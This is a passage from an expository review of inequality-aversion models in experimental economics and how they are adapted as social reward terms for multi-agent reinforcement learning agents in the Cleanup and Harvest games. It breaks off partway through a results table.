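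These experiments compare groups, and a theory could correctly predict how many people in a group will cooperate but not which ones. An agent acting for one person needs to know about that person. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, had the same people play four games and withheld all results until the end. After dropping people whose answers did not imply a single value for each weight, they had 61 participants, none of whom were economists.

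They measured α from an ultimatum game over £20, in which each person stated whether she would accept each possible offer *s*. If the lowest offer she accepted was £6, they assumed that she was indifferent at £5.50 and solved *s* − α(20 − 2*s*) = 0, which gives an α of 0.61. To measure β, they had her make 21 choices between keeping £20 while a stranger got nothing and splitting money equally with the stranger. The equal payment rose from zero to £20 each. If she first chose equality at £11 each, they assumed that she was indifferent at £10.50. Keeping the £20 is worth 20 − 20β to her, and setting this equal to 10.50 gives a β of 0.475.

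The distribution of α was close to the one Fehr and Schmidt had assumed. Values of β were somewhat higher, with 56 percent of people at 0.5 or above instead of the 40 percent they had assumed. But the two weights were unrelated (correlation −0.03), and 23 of the 61 people had a β larger than their α, which Fehr and Schmidt's model rules out.

Blanco and colleagues then used each person's weights to predict her other decisions. In the public goods game, each pound contributed returned £0.70 to each player, so nobody with a β below 0.3 should contribute. In the prisoner's dilemma, where one player moved first, mutual cooperation paid £14 each and mutual defection £10 each. If only one player defected, the defector got £17 and the cooperator £7. A second mover should match cooperation if her β is above 0.3.

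| Decision | People whose weights predict it | People who made it | Made it, among those predicted to | Made it, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Contribute nothing | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Cooperate as first mover | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
| Match a first mover's cooperation | 41 | 23 | 19 of 41 | 4 of 20 |

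(The first row omits two people who offered more than half, and the third assumes that first movers know how β is distributed.) In the first three rows, the predicted and actual totals are close enough that the difference could be due to chance. But the people whose weights predicted a decision were hardly more likely than others to make it. Of the 20 people predicted to contribute nothing, 13 contributed something. In the last row, the model badly overestimates how many people will match cooperation, but those with a high β were more than twice as likely as the others to do it.

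People who matched cooperation also tended to cooperate as first movers, contribute more and make higher offers, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.49, so their choices were not random. Blanco and colleagues suggest that the model captures different motives in different games, such as reciprocity in one and dislike of being ahead in another, and that a person with one strong motive need not have the others. With 61 people and one play of each game, the study could have missed a weak relationship. Still, measuring someone's α from the offers she refuses would have told a designer almost nothing about whether she would cooperate as a first mover.

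### The dispute over the calibration

A long argument about Fehr and Schmidt's numbers had begun earlier. Shaked (2005), in *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, a pamphlet he sent to several hundred game theorists, accused them of overstating their results. He pointed out that ultimatum experiments in which each person plays one role cannot show which α goes with which β, yet Fehr and Schmidt's calculations for public goods games with punishment assume that people with a high α also have a high β.

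Shaked also objected to the choice of 0.6 as the highest β. A lower value would have left no one to enforce contributions in the punishment game, and a value above 5/6 would have undermined the prediction of an unequal result when five responders compete for one proposer's offer. That result requires at least one responder who would accept anything, which has an 83 percent chance, and a proposer who prefers keeping nearly everything to sharing equally with one responder. If the 40 percent of people with the highest β had a value of 0.84, the chance of an unequal result would fall to 50 percent. Shaked concluded that the value of 0.6 already depended on the results of these games, which therefore could not test it.

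In *Experimental economics*, Binmore and Shaked (2010) used the affair as a case study to argue that the field should tighten its standards. They added that Fehr and Schmidt had changed the distribution in three later papers on contracts. In those papers, 60 percent of people have an α and β of zero, and 40 percent have an α of 2 and a β of 0.6.

In *On Inequity Aversion* (2009), Fehr and Schmidt replied that the 1999 calculation was only a first, admittedly crude test, and that they had never claimed the ultimatum data fixed a unique distribution. They said they had reduced four types to two because the contract games were too tedious to solve otherwise, and had used the same two in all three papers. They also defended using a theory that many individuals violate. In one of those papers, the model implies that promising a voluntary bonus works better than paying generously in advance, whatever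 the mix of fair and selfish people, and the experimental results matched. Binmore and Shaked preferred to explain behaviour by social norms, but Fehr and Schmidt argued that such an account can fit any result unless it has a rule for which norm applies when.

Eckel and Gintis (2010) defended the model with other experiments that support inequality aversion. In a rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked wrote that neither reply had challenged any fact in their critique.

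The critics were largely right about the calibration. Fehr and Schmidt conceded in their reply that other distributions would have fitted the ultimatum data, and Blanco and colleagues later found no sign of the correlation between α and β that the punishment result relies on. The objection about competing responders mattered less. Seven of Blanco and colleagues' 61 participants had a β above 0.83, and if that share of proposers refused to exploit the competition, the 83 percent would fall only to about 74. The dispute does not affect the proofs, including the one showing that a single selfish member can stop a group of fair-minded people from contributing, whatever the exact proportions in the population. The model is safer to use for understanding how selfish and fair-minded people affect one another than for setting the numbers in a reward function.

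### Types of people and the average person

Later researchers measured the weights directly, using many choices in which a person could raise or lower a stranger's payoff at different costs to herself. The review by Fehr and Charness, published in its final form in 2025, collects the results of one such test, which Rudolf Kerschbamer designed:

| | Altruistic | Inequality-averse | Spiteful | Selfish |
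|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five student samples | 28–50% | 7–12% | 2–10% | 29–58% |
| Four general samples | 12–47% | 23–68% | 8–14% | 5–20% |

"Altruistic" here means never wanting to lower the other person's payoff, so the term includes Charness and Rabin's social-welfare preferences. The table partly explains the earlier disagreement. Students rarely pay to lower the payoff of someone who is ahead of them, and Charness and Rabin studied mostly students. Inequality aversion is much more common in the general population, though the share varies widely, from 23 percent in Denmark to 65 and 68 percent in two German surveys.

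Three further studies, in Denmark and Switzerland, used an algorithm to determine the number of types. Each study found three: altruistic people (30 to 34 percent), inequality-averse people (37 to 51 percent) and mostly selfish people (15 to 33 percent). Between 67 and 85 percent of people in these samples therefore have some social preference.

Fehr and Charness also report a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi, who combined 297 estimates from 41 articles. The average α is 0.43 and the average β is 0.34. In dictator experiments alone they are 0.27 and 0.39, but in games where the other player can respond they are 0.73 and 0.21. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula for the smallest acceptable offer, a responder with an α of 0.27 accepts anything above 17 percent, while one with an α of 0.73 rejects anything below 30 percent. A designer who applied weights from one kind of experiment to the other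 would mispredict which offers people refuse.

Averaging people's weights can give wrong predictions even within one game. In a group of five with the simplified distribution from the contract papers, three people have an α and β of zero, and two have an α of 2 and a β of 0.6. The averages are 0.8 and 0.24, which describe none of the five. A person with the average weights would give nothing when dividing $10 with a stranger, because her β is below 0.5. In the group itself, three people would give nothing and two would give $5.

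As a responder, the average person accepts any offer of at least $3.08. A selfish proposer who believed that everyone was like the average person would offer $3.08 and expect to keep $6.92. But three of the five people accept any offer and the other two reject anything below $4, so $3.08 is more than the first three require and too little for the other two. The offer succeeds 60 percent of the time and earns the proposer $4.15 on average. Offering $4 would earn the proposer $6 for certain, and offering a cent would earn almost as much on average.

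### Merit, luck and opportunity

All these weights apply to inequality measured from an equal division, but people may no longer consider an equal division fair once somebody has earned more. In an experiment by Alexander Cappelen and colleagues, which Fehr and Charness describe, participants invested part of an endowment, and chance determined whether each got back two or four times the investment. Pairs then pooled what they had produced, and one person divided the total.

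Suppose she invested 100 at the high rate and he invested 50 at the low rate, so that she produced 400 and he produced 100. There are at least four ways to divide the 500 fairly:

| Idea of fairness | Her share | His share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (strict egalitarian) | 250 | 250 |
| Equal incomes after investment costs (inequality aversion) | 275 | 225 |
| In proportion to investment (liberal egalitarian) | 333 | 167 |
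| What each produced (libertarian) | 400 | 100 |

Cappelen and colleagues estimated that 43.5 percent of participants were strict egalitarians, 38.1 percent liberal egalitarians and 18.4 percent libertarians. The last two groups differ only in whether they think a participant may keep the benefit of a lucky rate of return. In a later study of Norwegian and German students, only 22.5 percent were strict egalitarians and 35 percent were libertarians.

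How much a person takes depends on what she thinks is fair and how much she cares about fairness. In the model, her utility is the amount she takes, *y*, minus γ(*y* − *F*)²/(2*X*), where *F* is the amount she thinks is fair, *X* is the total and γ is the weight she puts on fairness. She maximizes her utility by taking *F* + *X*/γ. Suppose there is 500 to divide. A strict egalitarian with a γ of 5 thinks 250 is fair and takes 350, which is 100 more. A liberal egalitarian with a γ of 30 who thinks about 333 is fair also takes 350, but that is only about 17 more than her fair amount. An observer who assumed that both considered an equal split fair would wrongly conclude that they were equally selfish.

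Ideals also differ between countries. Ingvild Almås and colleagues asked 65,800 people in 60 countries to redistribute $6 between two workers, one of whom had received all of it. On average, people left much more inequality when the richer worker had been more productive than when he had won a lottery. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for equal payoffs to 1 when one person has everything, was 0.26 higher. The difference was 0.5 to 0.6 in Canada, Australia and Portugal but close to zero in India and China, presumably because people there already accepted much of the inequality from the lottery. When the richer worker lost $2 for every $1 the poorer one gained, the Gini coefficient rose by only 0.05, so concern for the total had little influence here, although it mattered a great deal to Engelmann and Strobel's students.

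These judges had no money of their own at stake, so their answers show what they think is fair but not what they would pay for it. Fehr and two colleagues found that people who were selfish in ordinary division experiments stayed selfish when others had earned a claim. Seventy percent of altruistic people and 60 percent of inequality-averse people gave some weight to merit, and the rest always divided equally.

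Most people also judge merit by what someone achieved, even when the workers had unequal opportunities. In several experiments, participants learned that a disadvantaged worker would have performed much better under equal conditions, but they still largely rewarded actual performance. A reward function fitted to their judgements would pay less to a worker who had put in less effort because discrimination had made effort less worthwhile. It would accurately describe how most people judge, but a designer would still have to decide whether an agent should act on it.

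## Learning agents in Cleanup and Harvest

Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares what people have received once a game is over. A learning agent may act a thousand times before its game ends, and it needs a reward after every action. A designer who wants the agent to dislike inequality must therefore decide what it should compare at each step, such as when one agent has just eaten an apple and another has not. Much of the later work builds on the answer Hughes and colleagues gave in 2018. They adapted the formula to Cleanup and Harvest and found that dislike of being ahead solved the dilemma in Cleanup, while dislike of being behind was more effective in Harvest.

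### Rules of the two games

Both games put five agents on a grid, and each agent sees only the 15-by-15 window of squares around it. Eating an apple earns 1 point. Agents can also fine one another with a beam. A hit deducts 1 point from the agent that fired and 50 from the target, and a miss deducts nothing.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, and they grow more slowly as waste builds up in a river elsewhere on the map. At each step, new waste appears with a probability of 0.5 until it covers 40 percent of the river, at which point apples stop growing. An agent can remove waste with a second beam, but it has to leave the field to do so and earns nothing for cleaning. Every episode starts with the river at the 40 percent limit, so no agent can eat until at least one has cleaned. This makes Cleanup a public goods dilemma, like the upkeep of an irrigation channel.

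Harvest is a commons dilemma. It has no river, and apples grow back only near other apples:

| Other apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth at each step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |

An episode lasts 1,000 steps. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch gains 1 point for itself, but no more apples grow there for the rest of the episode, and all five agents share that loss.

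### Why the games are social dilemmas

To compare cooperation with defection, Hughes and colleagues altered the games so that some agents had to cooperate or defect. In Harvest, they prevented cooperators from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they took the cleaning beam away from defectors and gave the other agents a small reward for the group's success so they would learn to clean. They then plotted the average earnings in a *Schelling diagram*, which shows what one more agent would earn by cooperating or by defecting, for each possible number of other cooperators.

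In both games, agents received more reward when everyone cooperated than when everyone defected or when they were exploited. But for some numbers of cooperators, an agent received more reward by defecting, so both games are sequential social dilemmas. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes diagrams of the same two games that show even exploited cooperators receiving more reward than agents in a group where everyone defects.

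The temptation differs between the games, at least in the newer, faster versions from *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025). In Cleanup, the temptation is greed, because once enough agents clean the river, another agent earns more by staying in the field. In the open version of Harvest, it is fear instead. An agent does best to hold back if all the others do, but a single agent that over-harvests badly hurts the rest, and an agent that expects this does better to grab apples too.

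### A running comparison

The simplest way to adapt the formula is to apply it to the points each agent receives at each step. Suppose two agents take turns eating one apple per step, and each puts a weight of α = 1 on being behind and β = 0.5 on being ahead. At every step the eater gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the other agent gets −1. After four steps each has eaten two apples and has a total reward of −1. Although they shared the apples equally, each would have had a higher total reward, 0, if neither had eaten anything.

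A designer could instead compare the agents' total rewards at the end of the episode. That would be closest to Fehr and Schmidt's model, but an agent that receives one number after a thousand steps learns little about which of its actions caused the inequality.

Hughes and colleagues chose a method between these two. Each agent has a *smoothed reward trace*, a running total that gradually forgets:

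*e*ⱼ(*t*) = γλ *e*ⱼ(*t* − 1) + *r*ⱼ(*t*)

Here *r*ⱼ(*t*) is agent *j*'s material reward at step *t*, γ is the discount factor and λ is a number that the designer sets. If γλ is 0.9, an apple adds 1 to the trace when the agent eats it and still counts for 0.35 ten steps later. The agent's reward is then its own material reward minus the two Fehr-Schmidt penalties, calculated from the traces:

*u*ᵢ(*t*) = *r*ᵢ(*t*) − [α/(*n* − 1)] Σⱼ max(*e*ⱼ(*t*) − *e*ᵢ(*t*), 0) − [β/(*n* − 1)] Σⱼ max(*e*ᵢ(*t*) − *e*ⱼ(*t*), 0)

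(The original paper misprints the last term. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, give it correctly.)

With γλ at 0.9, the two agents who take turns now receive these rewards:

| Step | Eater | A's trace | B's trace | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | −1.000 |
| 2 | B | 0.9 | 1 | −0.100 | 0.950 |
| 3 | A | 1.81 | 0.9 | 0.545 | −0.910 |
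| 4 | B | 1.629 | 1.81 | −0.181 | 0.910 |
| Total | | | | 0.764 | −0.050 |

The trace reduces the penalty for taking turns but doesn't remove it. If the agents keep alternating, the lead of the agent that has just eaten settles at about half an apple, and each agent gains about 0.21 for every apple it eats.

Older rewards fade from the trace, so it measures recent income rather than wealth. Two agents who took turns cleaning and eating, swapping every 200 steps, could finish with equal totals but have very unequal traces for most of the episode. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) point out in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that an agent that has just cleaned the river looks worse off than the others even if apples will soon grow for it. Agents also have to observe the traces, for the same reason that the apple pickers in the earlier example needed to know both running totals. Hughes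 and colleagues let every agent see every trace.

### Cleaning and fining

Hughes and colleagues trained the agents with an actor-critic method, in which one part of the network estimates the reward to come and the other makes an action more likely if it turned out better than estimated. Each agent learned separately. The results depended on both the game and the kind of aversion:

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
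|---|---|---|
| No social term | Fail to cooperate | Fail to cooperate |
| Averse to being ahead | Large gain if most of the group shares the aversion | Small gain with all five |
| Averse to being behind | No gain | Larger gain, even with one in five |

In Cleanup, when all five agents disliked being ahead, two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste and the group collected many apples. An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty fastest by cleaning, because that produces apples for the others to eat. An agent that dislikes being behind can fine whoever is ahead, but the fine does not make cleaning any more attractive.

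In Harvest, agents must sometimes leave apples alone, and an agent's dislike of being ahead is a poor guide to when it should do so. Whether it is ahead depends on where the apples around it happen to be, which changes quickly. Fines work better because they penalize an agent while it is over-consuming.

A strong dislike of being behind can lead an agent to punish others even if it has no concern for the group. Suppose α is 5 and an agent's trace is 5 points below each of the other four. Its penalty is (5/4) × 20 = 25. If it fines one of them, it loses 1 point and falls 6 behind each of the remaining three, but it is no longer behind the agent it fined. Its penalty drops to 22.5, so after subtracting the lost point it is 1.5 better off in the same step. A selfish agent would lose 1 point by issuing the same fine and gain nothing in that step.

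Each fine destroys 51 points, the value of 51 apples, and Hughes and colleagues call the resulting cooperation "grossly inefficient". In Fehr and Schmidt's model of punishment, the threat of a fine is enough to sustain cooperation. Because the user of a fine here loses only 0.02 points for each point it removes from the target, a single enforcer in a group of five would need an α of only about 0.09. Learning agents, however, do not reason about threats. They learn to avoid fines by being fined, so the group loses points while they learn.

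Hughes and colleagues also checked whether the agents behave like people in dictator games. They put two agents in separate rooms with apples and gave one a button. Selfish agents never pressed it. Agents averse to being ahead often pressed a button that sent their own uneaten apples to the other room, and agents averse to being behind pressed one that destroyed a richer neighbour's apples. The rebuilt formula therefore still produces the gifts and spiteful-looking destruction that the original implies. These games test only the direction of the behaviour, not whether its size matches what people do.

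### The timing of the social signal

An agent in Harvest gains a point as soon as it takes the last apple in a patch, but the resulting loss is spread over hundreds of steps. The agent does many other things in that time, which makes it difficult to learn from the loss. A penalty for being ahead, or a fine from an agent that is behind, comes soon after the act. Hughes and colleagues therefore describe inequality aversion as an early warning system.

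In experiments, delaying the penalty for being ahead in Cleanup, or the penalty for being behind in Harvest, removed its benefit. The agents still disliked inequality, but the penalty no longer coincided with the behaviour that caused the inequality. Part of the penalties' success must therefore come from making the right behaviour easier to learn. A theory of what players want once they understand a game does not cover this effect.

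Hughes and colleagues add a simple argument about short-term payoffs. Suppose that *x* of *N* agents cooperate and earn *c* each, while defectors earn a larger amount *d*. A defector's lead over the average is (*d* − *c*)*x*/*N*, and it pays β times this lead. Cooperating is at least as good in the short term if

β*x*/*N* ≥ 1

This condition is harder to satisfy when few others cooperate, which fits the finding that most of the group in Cleanup had to share the aversion. But *x* cannot exceed *N*, so β must be at least 1. Fehr and Schmidt excluded such values, and the best value of β that Hughes and colleagues found was 0.05, so at first sight Hughes and colleagues' argument cannot explain their result.

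The trace can close the gap because an agent is penalized for the same lead at every step. While an agent is ahead of everyone, one extra apple raises its lead by 1 now, by γλ at the next step, by (γλ)² at the one after, and so on. If we ignore the discounting of later penalties, these increases add up to 1/(1 − γλ). If γλ is 0.9, the sum is 10, and a β of 0.05 has the effect of a single penalty of 0.5 per apple. If γλ is 0.95, the penalty is 1, and the apple is worth nothing to an agent that is ahead. Hughes and colleagues do not give γ or λ, so the strength of their agents' aversion is unknown.

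### Human weights and useful weights

They chose the weights by trying many values and keeping those that worked best, an α of 5 and a β of 0.05. In the meta-analysis that Fehr and Charness cite, people's average weights are 0.43 for α and 0.34 for β. The agents' α is more than ten times the human average, and higher than the value of 4 that Fehr and Schmidt assigned to the most averse tenth of people. The agents' β is less than a sixth of the human average.

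The trace makes the second comparison unreliable. A person in a one-shot game is penalized for a lead once, while an agent is penalized repeatedly, so a β of 0.05 could easily give the agent more guilt than the average person feels. The comparison for α does not have this problem, since repeated penalties only make the agents' dislike of being behind more extreme. Hughes and colleagues mostly studied the two aversions separately, so the weights need not describe a single agent, but this matters little. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022), an earlier version of that meta-analysis, found that α was larger than β in only 57 of 140 pairs of estimates.

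Hughes and colleagues present their work partly as an explanation of how people come to cooperate on a large scale. Their results support the weaker claim that a dislike of inequality can enable agents to learn to cooperate, but do not show that a dislike as strong as people's would be enough. A designer who wants cooperation can use whichever weights work best, human or not, but there is no reason to use an α of 5 in an agent meant to divide apples as its owner would.

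In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (Mehta and Shah, 2026), one agent chooses between a safe payment and a lottery for itself and a partner, and it receives a guilt penalty if a risky choice leaves the partner with less than the lottery's average. Mehta and Shah tried to copy people directly by setting the penalty from people's reports of how their happiness changed during such a task. These agents chose the safe option 46 percent of the time, close to the human rate of 48 percent, while selfish agents chose it only 10 percent. But the agents with the human-derived penalty had the lowest total return of the four groups, 18.4 against 22.7 for the selfish agents.

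This is weak evidence that matching people and maximising the total are different tasks. The human guilt weight was 1.118 with a standard error of 7.39, so the data hardly constrain it. Mehta and Shah trained each group only once, and the returns they add up may include the guilt penalty.

### Rewarding every agent with the group's total

If the goal is only a high collective return, the obvious reward is the collective return. A referee of Hughes and colleagues' paper asked why a designer who controls all the agents, as in robot soccer, should not use that reward.

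Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, describe how a shared reward can discourage one agent from acting. Suppose two soccer players learn from the number of goals their team scores, and one becomes the better scorer. The team usually does worse when the weaker player shoots than when that player leaves the ball to its partner, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting. It then gets no practice and never improves. Sunehag and colleagues call this the *lazy agent* problem, and they found it when a single learner controlled both players.

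Agents that each learn separately, using the group's total reward, have a related difficulty. An agent's reward rises when a teammate outside its view eats an apple, and it may credit whatever it was doing at the time. If five agents' rewards vary independently and by the same amount, each agent contributes only a fifth of the variance in the total. The larger the group, the less an agent can learn about its own actions from the total. An idle agent also receives the same reward as a hard-working one.

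Guo and colleagues measured the cost by varying how much each agent cared about the others. In the table, a weight of 0 means that an agent receives only its own reward and a weight of 1 means that it values everyone's equally:

| Weight on each other agent's reward | Return in Cleanup | Return in open Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1,780 | 283 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 | 393 |
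| 1 | 970 | 420 |

Rewarding agents with the group's total works far better than selfish rewards in both games. In Cleanup, though, agents rewarded this way earn little more than half of what they earn at a weight of 0.5. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some self-interest makes it easier for an agent to tell which of its actions led to reward. Returns at 0.5 and 0.75 varied widely between training runs, so the best weight is uncertain, but the drop at a weight of 1 is large. Open Harvest shows no such drop, and agents there learn restraint only with nearly full sharing.

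A designer who controls every agent should therefore not rule out rewarding each one with the group's total, though in some games a partial concern for others will do better. Hughes and colleagues had further reasons for avoiding a common reward. They wanted to study how concern for others could lead separate individuals to cooperate, which using a common reward would assume from the start. They also expected agents trained this way to adapt too closely to their particular partners, and noted that agents' rewards may be private in realistic settings. That last objection applies to their own method too, since every agent must see the others' traces.

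### Changing the goal

Designers often add rewards to help an agent learn without meaning to change what it should finally do. They might give a robot a small bonus for moving towards a door it has to open. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed which bonuses are safe. The designer assigns each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds this bonus when the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′:

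*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Over three states, the discounted bonuses are γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀) and then γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)], so the two terms with Φ(*s*₁) cancel. In a long sequence every potential except the first cancels, and the bonuses add up to −Φ(*s*₀), as long as the potentials are bounded. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that every policy's return from a given starting state changes by the same constant. The best policy therefore stays the best, and an agent cannot collect extra reward by cycling through the same states. Without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of bonus for moving between states guarantees this.

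*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) extends the theorem to games with several players, proving that such bonuses don't change the Nash equilibria. In Cleanup, a designer could make the potential rise with the cleanliness of the river, so that agents get a bonus when they clean and lose it as the waste returns. This might help them discover what cleaning does. But if an agent earned more by staying in the field while others cleaned, it would still earn more that way with the bonus.

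Inequality aversion has to change which policy an agent prefers. Suppose one policy gives an agent 10 apples and its partner none, while another gives them 8 each. An agent that counts only its own apples prefers the first. A bonus based on potentials might lower both returns by 3, to 7 and 5, and the first would still be better. If the agent instead compares its total with its partner's and subtracts its lead multiplied by a β of 0.5, the first policy is worth 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the second is worth 8, so it prefers the second. Using traces instead of totals changes the size of the penalties, but the agent still loses more the longer it stays ahead, and these penalties do not cancel.

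The social term therefore changes the agent's goal as well as helping it learn. The new goal is useful in a dilemma whose selfish equilibrium is bad, but it is risky because an agent can satisfy it by making others poorer, as with the fines in Harvest. The agent's own reward is then no longer evidence that the group is doing well. Hughes and colleagues measured success by the material rewards, deducting fines and leaving out the social term.

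### Guilt and exploitation

The main weakness that Hughes and colleagues acknowledge is that guilty agents, which are averse to being ahead, are easy to exploit. In Cleanup, a guilty agent has a social reason to clean only while it is ahead of somebody. If selfish agents occupy the field and eat most of the apples, it is no longer ahead of them, and any cleaning it does mainly feeds them. It also has no reason to fine them, because it does not mind being behind. The same referee concluded that guilt is probably a bad idea for a designer who controls only some of the agents.

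Adding some dislike of being behind would make the agent harder to exploit, but would also bring back the costly fines. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) has its agents compare reputations as well as effort. They mainly dislike having a worse reputation than their peers, but they also dislike being exploited by peers who contribute much less.

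Hughes and colleagues name two more limits. The designer has to choose how many agents get each kind of aversion, and a mixture that works in one game may fail in another. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, a follow-up from the same year, adjusts the social reward through an evolutionary process instead of by hand. Their agents also react to past rewards instead of predicting future ones, which causes trouble when outcomes depend heavily on chance. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* replaces the traces of past rewards with expected future returns and tests its agents in a version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam fails half the time. These agents earned more in total and shared it more equally than inequality-averse agents. But they also valued the others' gains directly, which may explain part of the improvement.

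Another referee doubted that the results would hold beyond a few selected games, and later experiments with unequal agents support that doubt. Demir and colleagues ran Harvest with ten agents, half earning 0.5 per apple and half 1.5. The low earners fell behind whatever they did, and under the inequality-averse reward they stopped moving. Inequality-averse agents also did poorly in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025), where two of four agents started farther from the apples. The formula penalizes any reward gap as guilt or envy, even when it comes from an agent's position or pay rather than its greed.

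## Agents that cannot see each other's rewards

In Cleanup and Harvest, the program gives each inequality-averse agent a running total of every agent's reward. Outside a simulation, no agent has this information. Two self-driving cars from rival manufacturers can detect each other braking and turning, but neither receives the number that the other's software is designed to increase. A designer who wants such agents to take one another's welfare into account has to give them another way to estimate it. She also has to decide what counts as a good outcome for the group, because the group that produces the most may leave some of its members with nothing.

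### Three social terms

Mohamed and colleagues compared three social terms that an agent can add to its own reward. The table shows how each term changes when another agent gains 2 points. In this example, the agent has 10 points, its two neighbours have 12 and 4, α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and the angle φ is 45 degrees.

| Social term | Formula | Richer neighbour gains 2 | Poorer neighbour gains 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
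| Pure benevolence | α × others' average | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Social value orientation | α × (cos φ × own + sin φ × others' average) | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Inequality aversion | the two Fehr-Schmidt penalties | −0.50 | +0.25 |

A benevolent agent values any gain, whoever receives it. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) used such a reward in stag hunts, where agents defect only out of fear. They found that the group was more likely to learn to cooperate when just one agent cared about its partners' rewards, and that caring could raise that agent's own long-run payoff.

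*Social value orientation* is a term from social psychology for how a person tends to divide resources between herself and others. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave learning agents such orientations. Their results suggest that agents from groups with mixed orientations learn more general and successful policies than agents from uniform groups. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) found that an agent trained to respond to partners with varied orientations coped better with unfamiliar partners, though only in some situations.

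Two different formulas go by this name. In the table, the angle sets the ratio between the *weights* on the agent's own outcome and the others'. At 0 degrees the agent ignores the others, and at 45 degrees the term counts both equally. In the version that Demir and colleagues use, the angle sets a target ratio between the *outcomes* themselves, and any departure from it lowers the agent's reward. With a target of 45 degrees, the penalty is lowest when everyone has the same outcome, so the agent behaves much like an inequality-averse one. When Demir and colleagues ran it in Harvest with some agents earning more per apple than others, the low earners singled out the high earners and zapped them, which removed them from the game for 25 steps. The formula in the table would not have given the low earners this incentive to equalize outcomes.

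### Judging others by one's own rewards

All three terms depend on the other agents' rewards. Mohamed and colleagues withhold these rewards and have each agent estimate them from its own experience. For example, an agent that has learned from eating apples that each one earns a point will assume that another agent it sees eating an apple also earns a point.

Each agent trains a small network to predict its own reward from what it saw, what it did and what it saw next. It then applies the network to what every other agent saw and did, keeps a running total of the predicted rewards for each agent, and uses these totals in an ordinary social term. This works because the game rewards every agent for the same events and centres each agent's view on that agent, so a network trained on one agent's rewards can also predict the others'. The social term stays off for the first 20,000 steps while the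 network learns. If an agent settles into cleaning, its network might stop predicting the reward for apples correctly, so each agent also stores up to 2,048 of its own rewarded moments and keeps training the network on them.

During training, the method still needs every other agent's observations and actions. In the main experiments every agent can see the whole map, so this adds little to what an agent could learn by watching. But if each agent sees only its own surroundings, the method gives it the view from someone else's position, as if one car received a rival's camera feed. Demir and colleagues instead have agents that come within sight of each other exchange reports of how they and others are doing. Those reports would have to be honest, and an agent with a different owner might gain by pretending to be poor.

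Running totals of reward make an agent that has just cleaned the river look badly off, so Mohamed and colleagues add a *look-ahead* to each total. To compute it, the agent applies its own critic, the part of its network that predicts future reward, to the other agent's position and multiplies the prediction by (1 − γ)/(1 − γλ).

This factor puts the two quantities on the same scale. Suppose an agent eats one apple every ten steps, γ is 0.99 and γλ is 0.9. Its running total averages 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, and the critic's estimate is 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. Multiplying the estimate by the factor, 0.01/0.1, also gives 1.

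Mohamed and colleagues say that the look-ahead stops an agent from treating a cleaner as far poorer than it is. This can be true only if the critic assigns a higher value to the cleaner's position than to the eater's, since adding the same amount to both would leave the gap between them unchanged. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

### Changing the reward or the policy update

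A designer can put the estimates in either of two places. Hughes and colleagues put them in the reward, the more obvious choice, so the agent learns to expect the social penalties and avoid situations that lead to them.

The other place to add social preferences is the policy update, in which the agent scores each action by how much better the outcome was than its critic predicted. Mohamed and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and modify this score. A benevolent agent adds α times the average of the others' scores to its own and updates on the sum. If it strips a patch in Harvest, its own score may be high, but the others' scores turn negative because their positions lose value, which makes the agent less likely to strip a patch again.

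This works badly for inequality aversion. When an agent is ahead of another, the policy update only moves some weight from its own score to the other agent's. With five agents and a β of 0.4, an agent that is ahead of everybody puts a weight of 0.6 on its own score and 0.1 on each of the others'. The update doesn't penalize being ahead in itself, so the agent has no reason to stop. In Cleanup, these agents earned 590 points as a group, compared with 1,353 when the penalty was part of the reward and included the look-ahead.

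### Total production and equal shares in Cleanup

Mohamed and colleagues tuned every type of agent on three random seeds, then fixed the settings and trained new agents from scratch on eight other seeds. The table shows averages over those eight runs for groups of five agents in Cleanup, using the settings that gave the highest total production during tuning. "Estimated" agents never saw the others' rewards.

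| Agents | Collective return | Nash welfare | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No social term | 248 ± 198 | 37 | 5 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 ± 289 | 70 | 0 |
| Benevolent, estimated, in the policy update | 1,286 ± 141 | 214 | 83 |
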